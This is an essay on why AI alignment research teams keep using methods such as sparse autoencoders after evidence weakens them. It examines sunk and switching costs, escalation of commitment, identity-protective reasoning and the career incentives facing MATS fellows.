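# Why alignment research programmes continue after their foundations weaken: sunk costs, shared tools, careers and stopping rules

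## What a research team invests in a method, and when past investment should count

Alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Most teams organise their work around a method, such as a way of reading what goes on inside a model or of changing what it has learned. Later evidence sometimes weakens a team's reason for choosing its method. Whether the team should then continue depends partly on the evidence and partly on costs, and past spending tends to make these harder to separate.

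Many of the examples come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. When the trained model processes a text, each layer computes another list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers hope to use weights and activations to spot dangerous reasoning, predict what a model will do in new situations, and change its behaviour.

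### Reading and editing a model

A single number in the list of activations rarely stands for a single thing. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, provided that each concept is active only rarely. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) came out of this idea. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoding step is

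$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations, and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ gives the strength of each direction, which is zero for most of them. $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A second matrix, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, turns the strengths back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$. Its columns are the learned directions, which together make up the trained dictionary that teams often release for others to use. The training loss penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. The dictionary has far more entries than $\mathbf{x}$ has numbers because, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, a larger dictionary can rebuild each input from only a few entries.

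Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they inspect the entries afterwards and try to say what each one responds to. The reconstruction also loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers ran GPT-4 on the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary, and GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

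A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers collect labelled examples (harmful request, harmless request), record the model's activations on each, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. The probe detects only the distinction they labelled, but it takes few resources to build.

Model editing changes a model's weights instead of reading its activations. It aims to alter one piece of what the model has learned, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without retraining the model or changing anything else. In the common locate-then-edit version, researchers first find where the fact seems to be stored and then change the weights there.

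To judge any of these methods, a team needs a baseline (the simplest reasonable alternative) and preferably a downstream task. A downstream task is one that people can describe without mentioning the method under test, such as detecting harmful requests. Rebuilding activations from a small number of dictionary entries doesn't count, because nobody outside the field wants it done for its own sake.

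### What counts as evidence against a method

The clearest bad news for a method is that it loses to a baseline. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported such a result in 2025. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to recognise harmful intent, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, disguised with tricks absent from the training set. A linear probe scored about 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Classifiers built on a single entry from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary did worse, and those built on five or more came close but generally stayed behind. The 2025 conference paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly found, across many datasets, that adding SAEs to a collection of baseline methods gave no consistent improvement over the baselines alone. In *Takeaways from our recent work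 on SAE probing*, researchers who say they wanted SAEs to win report that early gains kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

When a team's method loses a comparison, how far the team should change course depends on which method won. In an exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that if SAEs lose to a technique from outside interpretability, people should think less of interpretability as a whole, not of SAEs in particular. He counts a linear probe as an outside technique when researchers use it only to classify. If he is right, a team that responds by switching to another interpretability method may have drawn too narrow a conclusion.

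The DeepMind team had expected classifiers that use only a few dictionary entries to hold up better on unfamiliar data, because they would have less room to fit accidental patterns. Instead, these classifiers did almost perfectly on familiar data but carried over less well than the ordinary probe. This is worse for the method than a narrow loss on some arbitrary task, since the prediction came from the theory of why SAEs should help. (The philosopher Imre Lakatos made successful new predictions central to his account of whether a research programme is advancing.) But the team later became unsure whether even an ideal SAE would have passed, which makes the failed prediction weaker evidence against the method.

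Controls avoid some of that uncertainty, because the experimenters know the right answer beforehand or know that there is nothing to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Defenders cannot reply that the true features are unknown, but they can still reply that a language model's activations may not resemble the artificial data.

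Sometimes the weakness is in the rationale, the claim that made the method worth trying. SAEs are based on the assumption that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. Sharkey and colleagues separate a strong version of this claim, that all concepts work this way, from a weak one, that some do. Several studies have shown the strong version to be false for some models, while the success of linear probes supports the weak one. How much this weakens the case for SAEs therefore depends on what a team hoped to get from them. Marks makes the same point, saying that people who saw SAEs as a step towards an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation have to revise their views more than those who wanted a rough tool for grouping activations.

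### Code, computing time and people

By the time such evidence arrives, a team has usually invested a good deal in its method. Some of that investment is easy to see, such as software, computing time and trained dictionaries. SAEs take a lot of computing because researchers must train one for every layer they want to study, and each typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Disappointing results can lead a team to invest even more. When the DeepMind team got such results from the dictionaries it had already released, it suspected that they had been trained on too few real conversations, so it trained them further on chat transcripts to make the comparison fair. The scores improved, but not enough to match the probe.

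Other investments don't appear in a budget. Researchers learn which training settings work and how to interpret a dictionary entry. They become known for the method, and students join them and base a thesis or first paper on it.

Some of a team's investment in a method is sunk cost, which no present choice can recover. Sunk costs include time and effort as well as money, as the psychologists Arkes and Blumer noted in 1985. The standard advice is to ignore them. The UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), tells officials to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal but still count the opportunity cost of resources they have already paid for. If a laboratory reserved a block of computing time last year, using it costs nothing more, but any hours spent on the old method are unavailable for a new one.

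Switching cost, by contrast, is the time and money a team would still have to spend to move from one method to another, for example on retraining people or rebuilding tools. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to investments specific to one supplier that a buyer must duplicate for the next, and gives learning a new software package as an example. The size of the old investment is a poor guide to the switching cost. A team may be able to keep evaluation code that took three years to write but have to repeat a student's training that took only three weeks.

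### Comparing the options

It follows from these definitions that a team should choose the option with the greatest future value after subtracting future costs. Past spending is not part of the calculation. The switching cost counts against the alternative, since only a team that leaves its current method incurs it.

In a hypothetical case, each project done with the old method yields 20 units of value and uses resources worth 5 units. Each project done with the new method yields 30 and uses 10, and switching uses a one-time 8. Over $n$ projects, the old method has a net value of $15n$ and the new one has a net value of $20n - 8$.

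| Projects still to run | Stay with the old method | Switch to the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 32 |
| 5 | 75 | 92 |

The team should stay with its method if it counts only one project, but switch if it counts two. A short horizon therefore favours staying, even when the team reasons correctly. Two groups can agree on every per-project figure and still reach opposite decisions because one has a year of funding left and the other has five. Under *The Green Book 2026*, officials should assess a proposal over its whole lifetime to avoid short-termism, and the standard period is ten years for most proposals other than building works. AI researchers can only guess whether any method will stay useful for that long, and a team that wants to stay can make its case look better by guessing a shorter period.

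If the team has already spent 100 on the old method, subtracting that from both options over one project gives −85 for staying and −88 for switching, so the gap is still 3. Negative evidence does change the answer, because it lowers the value the team can expect in future. If a lost comparison cuts the old method's yield from 20 to 16, staying is worth 11 and switching, at 12, is better even over a single project.

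A team should be just as suspicious of the new method's numbers, because it knows its old method's faults in detail and may know the alternative only from other people's papers. If the new method is equally likely to yield 30 or 10, its expected yield is 20 and its net value is 10 per project, before subtracting what the team would spend on switching. The old method's net value is 15, so it is better over any number of projects.

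### Four reasons for continuing

Teams that persist after bad news look much the same from outside, whatever their reasons. The best-known reason is the sunk cost error. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) describe a manager who buys production equipment, soon learns of cheaper equipment for the same job, and refuses to switch because he does not want to waste the first investment. In the invented case, the team makes this error if it thinks the 100 is lost only by leaving the method. Social scientists have documented such behaviour extensively.

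Real switching costs can lead a team to the same decision without any mistake, as they do over one project in the table. Better reasoning will not change this team's decision, but a grant that covers the switching cost of 8 might.

Private incentives are a third reason, and here Kanodia and colleagues offer a model. A manager must choose between two projects, one of which suits the circumstances. Talented managers are more likely to see the circumstances at the outset. A manager who fails to see them has to guess, and discovers partway through whether the guess was right. The model assumes that after a wrong guess the switch is worth making:

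$$(x_H - x_L)(P_m - P_u) > C$$

The left side is the gap between a high and a low return, multiplied by how much a well-matched project raises the chance of the high one. $C$ is the cost of switching. Future employers see which projects the manager chose and how they turned out, but not what he knew at the time. If he switches, they learn that he lacked foresight. His expected wage rises with his reputation for talent, so under certain conditions he stays with the worse project. When everyone can see the same information, he always switches, presumably because staying would no longer hide his lack of foresight.

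The model concerns managers and wages and includes no data about scientists, but the parallel is close enough to be useful. When a research leader abandons a method she has championed, funders and future employers learn something about her original judgement. She can more easily avoid abandoning it while only her team knows about the unfavourable results. Persisting for this reason can be rational for her, even though the funder bears much of the loss.

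Finally, a team may judge correctly that the method is still worth using. Past investment can reasonably count in this judgement, either as evidence about the future or because it limits what the team can do next. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, list information, reputation, and limits of money and time among the reasons it can be rational to react to sunk costs. In the invented case, the first project with the new method requires 18, including the move, so a team with 12 left cannot do it, however good the long-run return.

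A less obvious reason to count past investment is that it can carry information. The economics paper *Mnemonomics* considers an investor who no longer remembers the original profit forecast. A large past investment suggests that the forecast was good enough to justify it, which is a reason to continue. But if high costs so far predict high costs to come, the same investment is a reason to stop. A researcher who inherits an expensive codebase from colleagues who have left is in a similar position, though if they wrote down why they built it, their explanation is a better guide than the amount they spent.

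For SAEs there was a respectable case of this kind in 2025. The DeepMind team found its dictionaries useful for cleaning data. One entry responded to question marks, and it revealed that only the harmless prompts in an early version of the dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues also pointed to a small change in the training loss that seemed to have reduced some known faults, and they warned that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones. That difficulty is a fair reason for patience, but it also means that a team staying with the method for some other reason can say, and may well believe, that the remaining problems are fixable.

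## Escalating commitment and the defence of group identity in scientific teams

A research leader may be right that her method's remaining problems are fixable, but psychologists have described two ways she could come to believe this without good evidence. In escalation of commitment, people put more into a course of action after bad news about it because they chose it themselves. In identity-protective reasoning, people weigh evidence in ways that protect their standing in their group. A laboratory can counter escalation by appointing a new leader, who has no earlier choice to defend. But if she comes from the same group, she has just as much standing to lose.

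### From a choice to further investment

According to the escalation account, people respond to bad news about a choice they are personally responsible for by investing more in it. For example, a researcher might build a team around sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and then find that they perform worse than a linear probe. The result threatens her view of herself as competent, and she wants to show herself and others that the choice was sound. Stopping would mean admitting that it wasn't, while investing more keeps open the chance that it will pay off.

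The organisational psychologist Barry Staw (1976) tested for escalating commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in which 240 business students played a manager at a company with falling income. Some students chose whether the consumer or industrial product line would get an extra $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines.

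Staw found that students gave far more money to a failing product line when they had chosen it themselves than when they had inherited it. The experiment had to vary both who chose the line and how well it did, because funding a failing line does not by itself show escalation. A student who thinks a struggling line deserves help should fund it no matter who chose it.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) tested only participants who were responsible for a failed choice, and saw no escalation. Some participants cut funding for the line they had chosen, and others gave the two lines similar amounts. In *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave Staw's scenario to Polish speakers and analysed 365 responses, about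 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more to whichever line was doing better. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists that failed replication and a 2022 attempt with mixed results. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support.

Staw had asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their first choice, a step that may matter for research teams. Białek and colleagues left it out, partly because the hypothesis doesn't mention it and partly because writing a justification could improve people's memory of the facts. If writing the justification committed Staw's students to their choice, the failed replication is weak evidence about research leaders, who regularly defend their methods in grant applications and papers. In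 that case, however, responsibility alone doesn't produce escalation, and the account above needs to include written justification.

Escalation may not require responsibility for the earlier decision. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports that, in a sample of 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad outcomes both increased escalation, but escalation also occurred without them. So people sometimes keep investing when they have no failed choice of their own to justify.

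People do not seem to defend a choice by avoiding unwelcome facts. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias in which information people looked for after bad news, contrary to a widely cited earlier study. Any bias would then have to arise when people interpret what they find, so a team could read every critical paper about its method and still be escalating its commitment.

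### Money already spent

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) emphasised waste more than responsibility, proposing that people continue because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted the money. In their best-known scenario, an airline company is developing a plane that radar cannot detect when another firm starts selling one that is faster and cheaper to run. They asked students whether to spend the remaining research money, and varied how much the company had already spent and whether the student took the role of its president.

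| Who decides | State of the project | Still to spend | Students who would spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| You, as president | 90% complete | $1 million | 41 of 48 |
| You, as president | Not begun | $1 million | 10 of 60 |
| You, as president | Not begun | $10 million | 10 of 60 |
| Another company | 90% complete | $1 million | 37 of 58 |
| Another company | Not begun | $1 million | 2 of 37 |

Students were far more willing to finish the plane than to start it. Personal involvement mattered much less, since most would finish the plane even for a company that wasn't theirs. In a further experiment, students rated the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 when the project was nearly complete and at 34 when it had not begun. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or people raised it to fit a decision they had already made.

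No pair of questions keeps both the remaining cost and the resulting plane the same. When the project is 90% complete, another $1 million buys a plane with $10 million of development behind it, whereas a project that hasn't begun would need the full $10 million to produce the same plane. Some students may therefore have chosen to continue because the remaining money would buy more. Even so, it is hard to see why so many wanted a plane that a competitor had already beaten.

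Garland and Conlon (1998) offer another explanation, which is that finishing a project gradually replaces the goals people had when they started. In their studies with bank managers, Chinese graduate students and business students, willingness to continue depended on how close the project was to completion, and they saw no typical sunk cost effect. Finishing could easily become the goal in interpretability. A team can say that it has trained dictionaries for 90% of a model's layers, but it can rarely say how close it is to detecting dangerous reasoning. Finishing the last few layers may then feel more urgent than asking whether anyone should use the dictionaries.

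The answers to two ski-trip questions also weaken Arkes and Blumer's reading. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 trip and a $50 trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the expensive trip anyway. Later, as a test of personal involvement, Arkes and Blumer asked 86 students to imagine winning a free choice between the same trips, and 44 chose the one worth $100. These students had spent nothing, so a sunk cost cannot explain their choice. Perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, even though the question said they would enjoy the cheaper one more.

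In Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment, the first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Arkes and Blumer dropped six who had bought as couples and counted how many tickets the others used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid in full used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five, the groups no longer differed significantly. This is modest evidence, because each group had fewer than 20 people and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one. If it is right, the effect of a particular payment fades within months, but research teams keep investing more.

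Another scenario is closer to the situation of a team that has just built its tools. Students imagined that they owned a printing company and had spent $200,000 on either new trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered them a press for $10,000 that was 50% faster than their own and cost half as much to run. Among students who had bought trucks, 49 of 64 took the offer, compared with 43 of 81 among those who had bought a press. By the same logic, a team may be most reluctant to try a linear probe, which takes little compute, just after it has used a lot of compute to train a dictionary.

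Arkes and Blumer also draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Write $L(x)$ for how bad a loss of $x$ feels. Suppose that a team has already lost $p$, that another month of work will cost $c$, and that the month will bring a gain worth $v$. If the team adds the new cost to the old loss, it continues when

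$$v - L(c + p) > -L(p)$$

Take $L(x) = \sqrt{x}$, $c = 9$ and $v = 3$. A team with no earlier losses is indifferent between continuing and stopping, since $3 - \sqrt{9} = 0$. A team that has already lost 16 compares $3 - \sqrt{25} = -2$ with $-\sqrt{16} = -4$ and continues. The month has the same value and adds the same loss in both cases, but the added loss feels smaller to a team that has already lost 16. This could also affect a new leader if she thinks of the team's past losses as her own.

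Knowing about sunk costs did not stop students from being influenced by them. Arkes and Blumer gave the original ski-trip question to 61 economics students who had studied the concept in lectures and their textbook that semester. Twenty of them chose the expensive trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

### What strengthens and weakens escalation

By 2012, researchers had proposed many causes of escalation but had seldom compared them. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) tested these explanations in a meta-analysis of existing studies and found that sunk costs and personal responsibility for the first decision both increased escalation on average. An older study limited to sunk costs, *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, found a large average effect across 20 experiments, and a larger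 effect for information technology projects than for others. The information technology experiments are the closest this literature comes to AI research, though most participants in such experiments respond to a written scenario and have no project of their own. Such averages can also be too high if researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined ways to reduce escalation in commercial lending, where a loan officer may keep backing a borrower in trouble. Closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation. But some officers avoided these interventions by refusing to downgrade risky borrowers, and they escalated their commitment to those borrowers. A laboratory that reviews every project with negative results would give team leaders a similar reason not to call a result negative.

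Barton, Duchon and Dunegan also tested, in a working organisation, whether it helps to make different people responsible for the first decision and for later ones, and found that it did only under some conditions. One difficulty in research is that the person who chose a method often understands it best, so a replacement is less biased but also knows less.

### Doubts about the bias, and defences of it

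Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that the sunk cost bias is weak in individuals and may even help them, because people who persist learn more about how a project turns out. He thinks the convincing cases come from organisations and probably have causes outside psychology, such as competition. A commenter in *Is sunk cost fallacy a fallacy*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, objects that learning cannot explain a standard example, in which someone goes to a football game in a blizzard because he paid for the ticket. He learns no more than he would have with a free ticket. The commenter adds that a problem confined to large organisations is still serious.

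Experimental evidence partly supports Gwern's view. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse effect in a task that measured their behaviour. They also cite a study of doctors who continued an unsuccessful treatment they would not have started for a new patient with identical symptoms. The second study is harder to reconcile with Gwern's view, though doctors may have reasons to continue a treatment that don't apply when starting one.

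If Gwern is right about organisations, teaching alignment researchers to recognise the sunk cost fallacy will do little. Funders would have to change the incentives that reward persistence, including career incentives. The results with economics students also suggest that teaching would do little, but for a different reason, because people who had just learned about sunk costs did no better than people who hadn't.

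Other writers accept that people respond to past investment but deny that this is always a mistake. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004) that people can reasonably want their earlier sacrifices not to have been in vain. Their present choices can still affect whether those sacrifices were in vain, because that can depend on what happens afterwards.

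A team that has worked on a method for three years may well want that work to have served a purpose, and Kelly gives no reason to call this preference irrational. It doesn't follow that the team should keep using the method. Continuing gives the earlier work a purpose only if the method eventually succeeds, whereas a careful account of why it failed can do so now. The funder may care only about what the next grant will produce.

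McAfee and colleagues give reputation as one practical reason for reacting to sunk costs, and it applies to teams as well as to individuals. People are more willing to join a project if they expect its leaders to finish it. A team that drops its methods at the first bad result may find that no student wants to learn them and no outside group wants to use its tools. So stopping too readily harms a team's prospects, however much it has already invested.

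A newer defence applies when the evidence does not settle the choice. IESE's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) presents work by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, who argue that people's preferences are often incomplete. Someone with no settled preference between two options may pick one more or less arbitrarily. Sticking with it keeps later decisions consistent with that choice and avoids the confusion of switching back and forth. A team that chose between two equally promising interpretability methods could reasonably stay with its choice for this reason. Once the other method has clearly proved better, the choice is not arbitrary and the argument no longer applies.

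The IESE article's examples are less persuasive because they are cases in which persistence worked. It mentions Apple's Lisa, a commercial failure whose graphical interface helped make the Macintosh possible, and Tu Youyou's long search through traditional Chinese recipes for a malaria treatment. Estimating how often persistence works would also require cases of researchers who searched just as long and found nothing.

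### Evidence and group membership

Sleesman told Delaware Public Media that people's sense of identity can become tied to a project. When several people share the project, they can form a group identity around it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has given the best-known account of how group identity affects reasoning. He points out that an ordinary citizen's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on policy, but she can lose her friends' trust if she holds an opinion they reject. It can therefore serve her interests to interpret evidence as her group does, even if that leads her to a false belief.

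In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested this on 1,111 American adults. They measured how well each person reasoned with numbers, then showed everyone a small table of results. Some participants saw results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84% of them improved, compared with 75% of those who used it. Someone who looked only at the largest number would conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer.

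When the data were about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers got the right answer more often, whichever answer that was. When the data were about a handgun ban, they did so mainly if the right answer suited their political outlook. Disagreement between liberals and conservatives was greatest among the most numerate. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that people use their reasoning skills selectively, accepting the obvious reading of a table when it favours their side and working through the numbers when it doesn't. This suggests that expertise would not protect scientific teams from this bias and might make them better at finding faults in unwelcome results.

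Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticise this kind of design in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). Experimenters can randomly assign the tables but not people's politics, and political groups differ in what they already believe. Someone who has seen good evidence that handgun bans reduce crime has a reason to double-check a table that shows the opposite, even if she doesn't care what her friends think. The table conflicts with both her group's position and her prior beliefs, so researchers cannot tell from the experiment which conflict made her suspicious.

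The same problem arises when researchers disagree about a method. Suppose one researcher gives a method an 80% chance of eventually beating linear probes and another gives it 30%. The method then loses a comparison, and both consider that result three times as likely if the method is a dead end as if it will eventually succeed. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the first should lower her estimate to about 57% and the second to about 13%. Both have treated the evidence correctly, yet they still disagree on whether the method will probably succeed. An observer who saw only their conclusions might well accuse the first of protecting her group.

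Kahan's account applies to a team named after its method only if members' standing depends on believing in the method. The name makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) group that values careful work may respect a member who shows that the dictionaries fail. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published unfavourable results about its own SAEs and then gave that line of work a lower priority, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the account.

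Being wrong would also have to harm a researcher much less than dissenting would. Kahan's citizen loses almost nothing personally by holding a false belief about handguns, but a researcher who misjudges her method can waste years on it. She may not discover the mistake for years, though, whereas her colleagues react to a sceptical remark at once. Which consideration is stronger probably depends on how quickly the field produces clear results.

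Finally, members would have to judge evidence differently from outsiders with the same knowledge and prior beliefs. To test this, an experimenter could ask researchers inside and outside the team how likely the method is to win a comparison, then show them a table of results in which the winner is chosen at random. The experimenter would then compare how insiders and outsiders who gave the same initial estimates rate the study's quality. If only the insiders found more faults when their method lost, their prior estimates would not explain the difference.

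### Evidence from psychologists and chemists

Large groups of laboratories have repeated many well-known psychology experiments, giving psychologists an unusual chance to study how scientists respond to bad news about their own field. In *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs About Effect Sizes After Replication Studies* (2021), McDiarmid and colleagues asked research psychologists for their beliefs about particular effects before and after four such projects. The psychologists changed their beliefs about as much as they had predicted, but less than they should have under a Bayesian model that assumed they trusted the results.

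The details fit neither escalation nor identity protection very well. McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that psychologists became more critical of a replication when criticism would have preserved their existing beliefs, or that those personally invested in an effect revised their beliefs less. The shortfall could instead reflect ordinary caution, such as a suspicion that the replication had missed something about the original procedure.

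These results are encouraging, but researchers who change their beliefs may not change what they work on. A psychologist can lower her estimate of an effect on a questionnaire and keep studying it because her students and grant depend on it. The respondents also knew that someone was tracking their beliefs, which may have made them more careful than they would be in the middle of a project.

Perignat and Fleming (2022), in *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, address decisions about projects more directly. They used interviews to compare how chemists in universities and in industry deal with sunk-cost bias. They describe how the optimism that carries scientists through setbacks also keeps them going when success has become unlikely, a difficulty that can't be removed entirely. They recommend controls that make the decision to continue depend on data, and they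 summarise academic and industrial practice in a decision matrix.

Interviews can show that chemists recognise the problem and what they do about it, but not how often they continue for too long, since that would require knowing how the projects they abandoned would have turned out. Hindsight can also make a failed project that seemed worth continuing at the time look to chemists like an obvious case of sunk cost bias.

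No study appears to have measured either escalation of commitment or identity-protective reasoning in AI researchers. Claims that an alignment team shows either one therefore rest on observations of the team's behaviour and on analogy with students, bank lenders, voters and other scientists. McDiarmid's design would be easy to adapt, because AI laboratories often publish comparisons between methods. Someone would need to record researchers' predictions before a comparison, ask them again afterwards, and check a year later what they were working on.

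## Fellowships and early-career researchers whose records rest on one method

A researcher who has lost faith in a method may still need it for her next paper. This is most likely early in her career, when employers may have only one paper to judge her by. Unlike an established researcher, a newcomer whose only paper is about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has no older work on other topics to point to if she drops them. She also may not have chosen the method herself.

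Newcomers to alignment research often write that first paper during a fellowship. MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, is a nonprofit that pays them to work with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. It has published a lot about how it selects fellows and what they do afterwards.

### From application to first paper

Applicants to MATS first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy. Those who pass the early assessments apply to individual streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors rank the applicants they want to work with, and MATS makes offers using both their rankings and the applicants' own. A fellow has therefore usually committed to a research area before starting a project.

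Experience in that area helps her get in. An unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, gives the formula that sorted applicants to the empirical track for summer 2026:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,(r \times R) + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

$R$, $T$ and $S$ are marks for research skills, technical execution and soft skills. The multiplier $r$ is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams she applied to, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. An applicant with 80 on all three marks would score 80, 74 or 64, depending only on how close her experience is. A mentor who has twelve weeks with a fellow can reasonably prefer someone who already knows the area. But the rule disadvantages applicants who want to use a fellowship to leave an area.

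The analysis also found that relevance-adjusted research skills were a much stronger predictor of which applicants interpretability streams ranked (standardised coefficient 0.81) than of which applicants were ranked by streams working on dangerous capabilities (0.10) or AI control (0.25). This is weak evidence, because the interpretability streams ranked only 41 of their 604 applicants and the calculation used five predictors. It also can't separate applicants' research ability from the relevance of their experience.

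Fellows' freedom to choose a project varies by stream. In the summer 2026 stream that Anthropic researchers ran with colleagues elsewhere, researchers pitched projects and fellows had about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. MATS's *Summer 2026* says that whoever pitched a project became its primary mentor, with the main say on key milestones. One cybersecurity stream assigned the direction, while a biosecurity mentor for autumn 2026 offers fellows wide latitude to propose their own topic.

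Fellows have little time for a second attempt. MATS describes the early weeks as a period for refining or rethinking the initial idea. Fellows usually submit a research plan midway and present their results at the end. If a fellow discovers in week eight of a twelve-week fellowship that a linear probe outperforms her method, she has four weeks to find something else to present.

MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and the programme accepts about 80% of applicants. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often receive further funding and mentorship to finish their project, which usually leads to a paper with them as first or joint first author. The extra time eases some of the pressure to have a result by week twelve, but it can also keep fellows on the same project with the same mentor for another year.

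Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, runs his stream differently. According to MATS (2025), about 32 candidates would spend five weeks exploring online, and about eight would continue to the twelve-week research phase. A candidate can therefore try a topic before committing to it. But she also has to impress her mentor within those five weeks, and it is up to him whether a careful negative result would do that.

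### What employers and selectors see

A research record matters both when people apply for a fellowship and when they finish it. Introducing *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-director, Nathan Labenz says applicants effectively need some tangible research output. MATS found that 75% of fellows in its summer 2023 cohort still saw their publication record as an obstacle to an alignment career when the programme ended.

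The mentor's opinion matters too. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, summarises a 2025 survey of 123 alumni in which 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A fellow keeps her skills if the method fails, but her résumé entry describes the project, and her reference comes from someone who probably believed in the method when the project began.

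A mentor's reference may not separate the quality of a fellow's work from its outcome. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026) found that mentors' ratings of fellows on different scales mostly rise and fall together, with one underlying factor explaining 60–70% of the variation, which it calls a halo effect. If a disappointing result lowers the mentor's general impression, a fellow who tested a bad method carefully may get a lukewarm reference. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

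### How many fellows, and in which areas

The fellowship has grown quickly, and the number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 | about 40 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |

MATS's *Summer 2025* also reports that 115 people applied to mentor that cohort. MATS had about three fellows per mentor in winter 2023–24 and only slightly more than one in summer 2026, so a typical mentor's change of mind should now affect a smaller share of each cohort. Popular mentors such as Nanda, who has worked with about 60 fellows, are an exception.

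In its announcement for the winter 2027 round, MATS reports 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. It gives no career figures by method. An alumna who moved from SAEs to monitoring AI agents would count towards the 75% just like one who still trains SAEs. To find out whether fellows get stuck with their first method, someone would have to record the method in each fellow's first paper and what she was working on a few years later, then compare methods that did well with methods that did badly.

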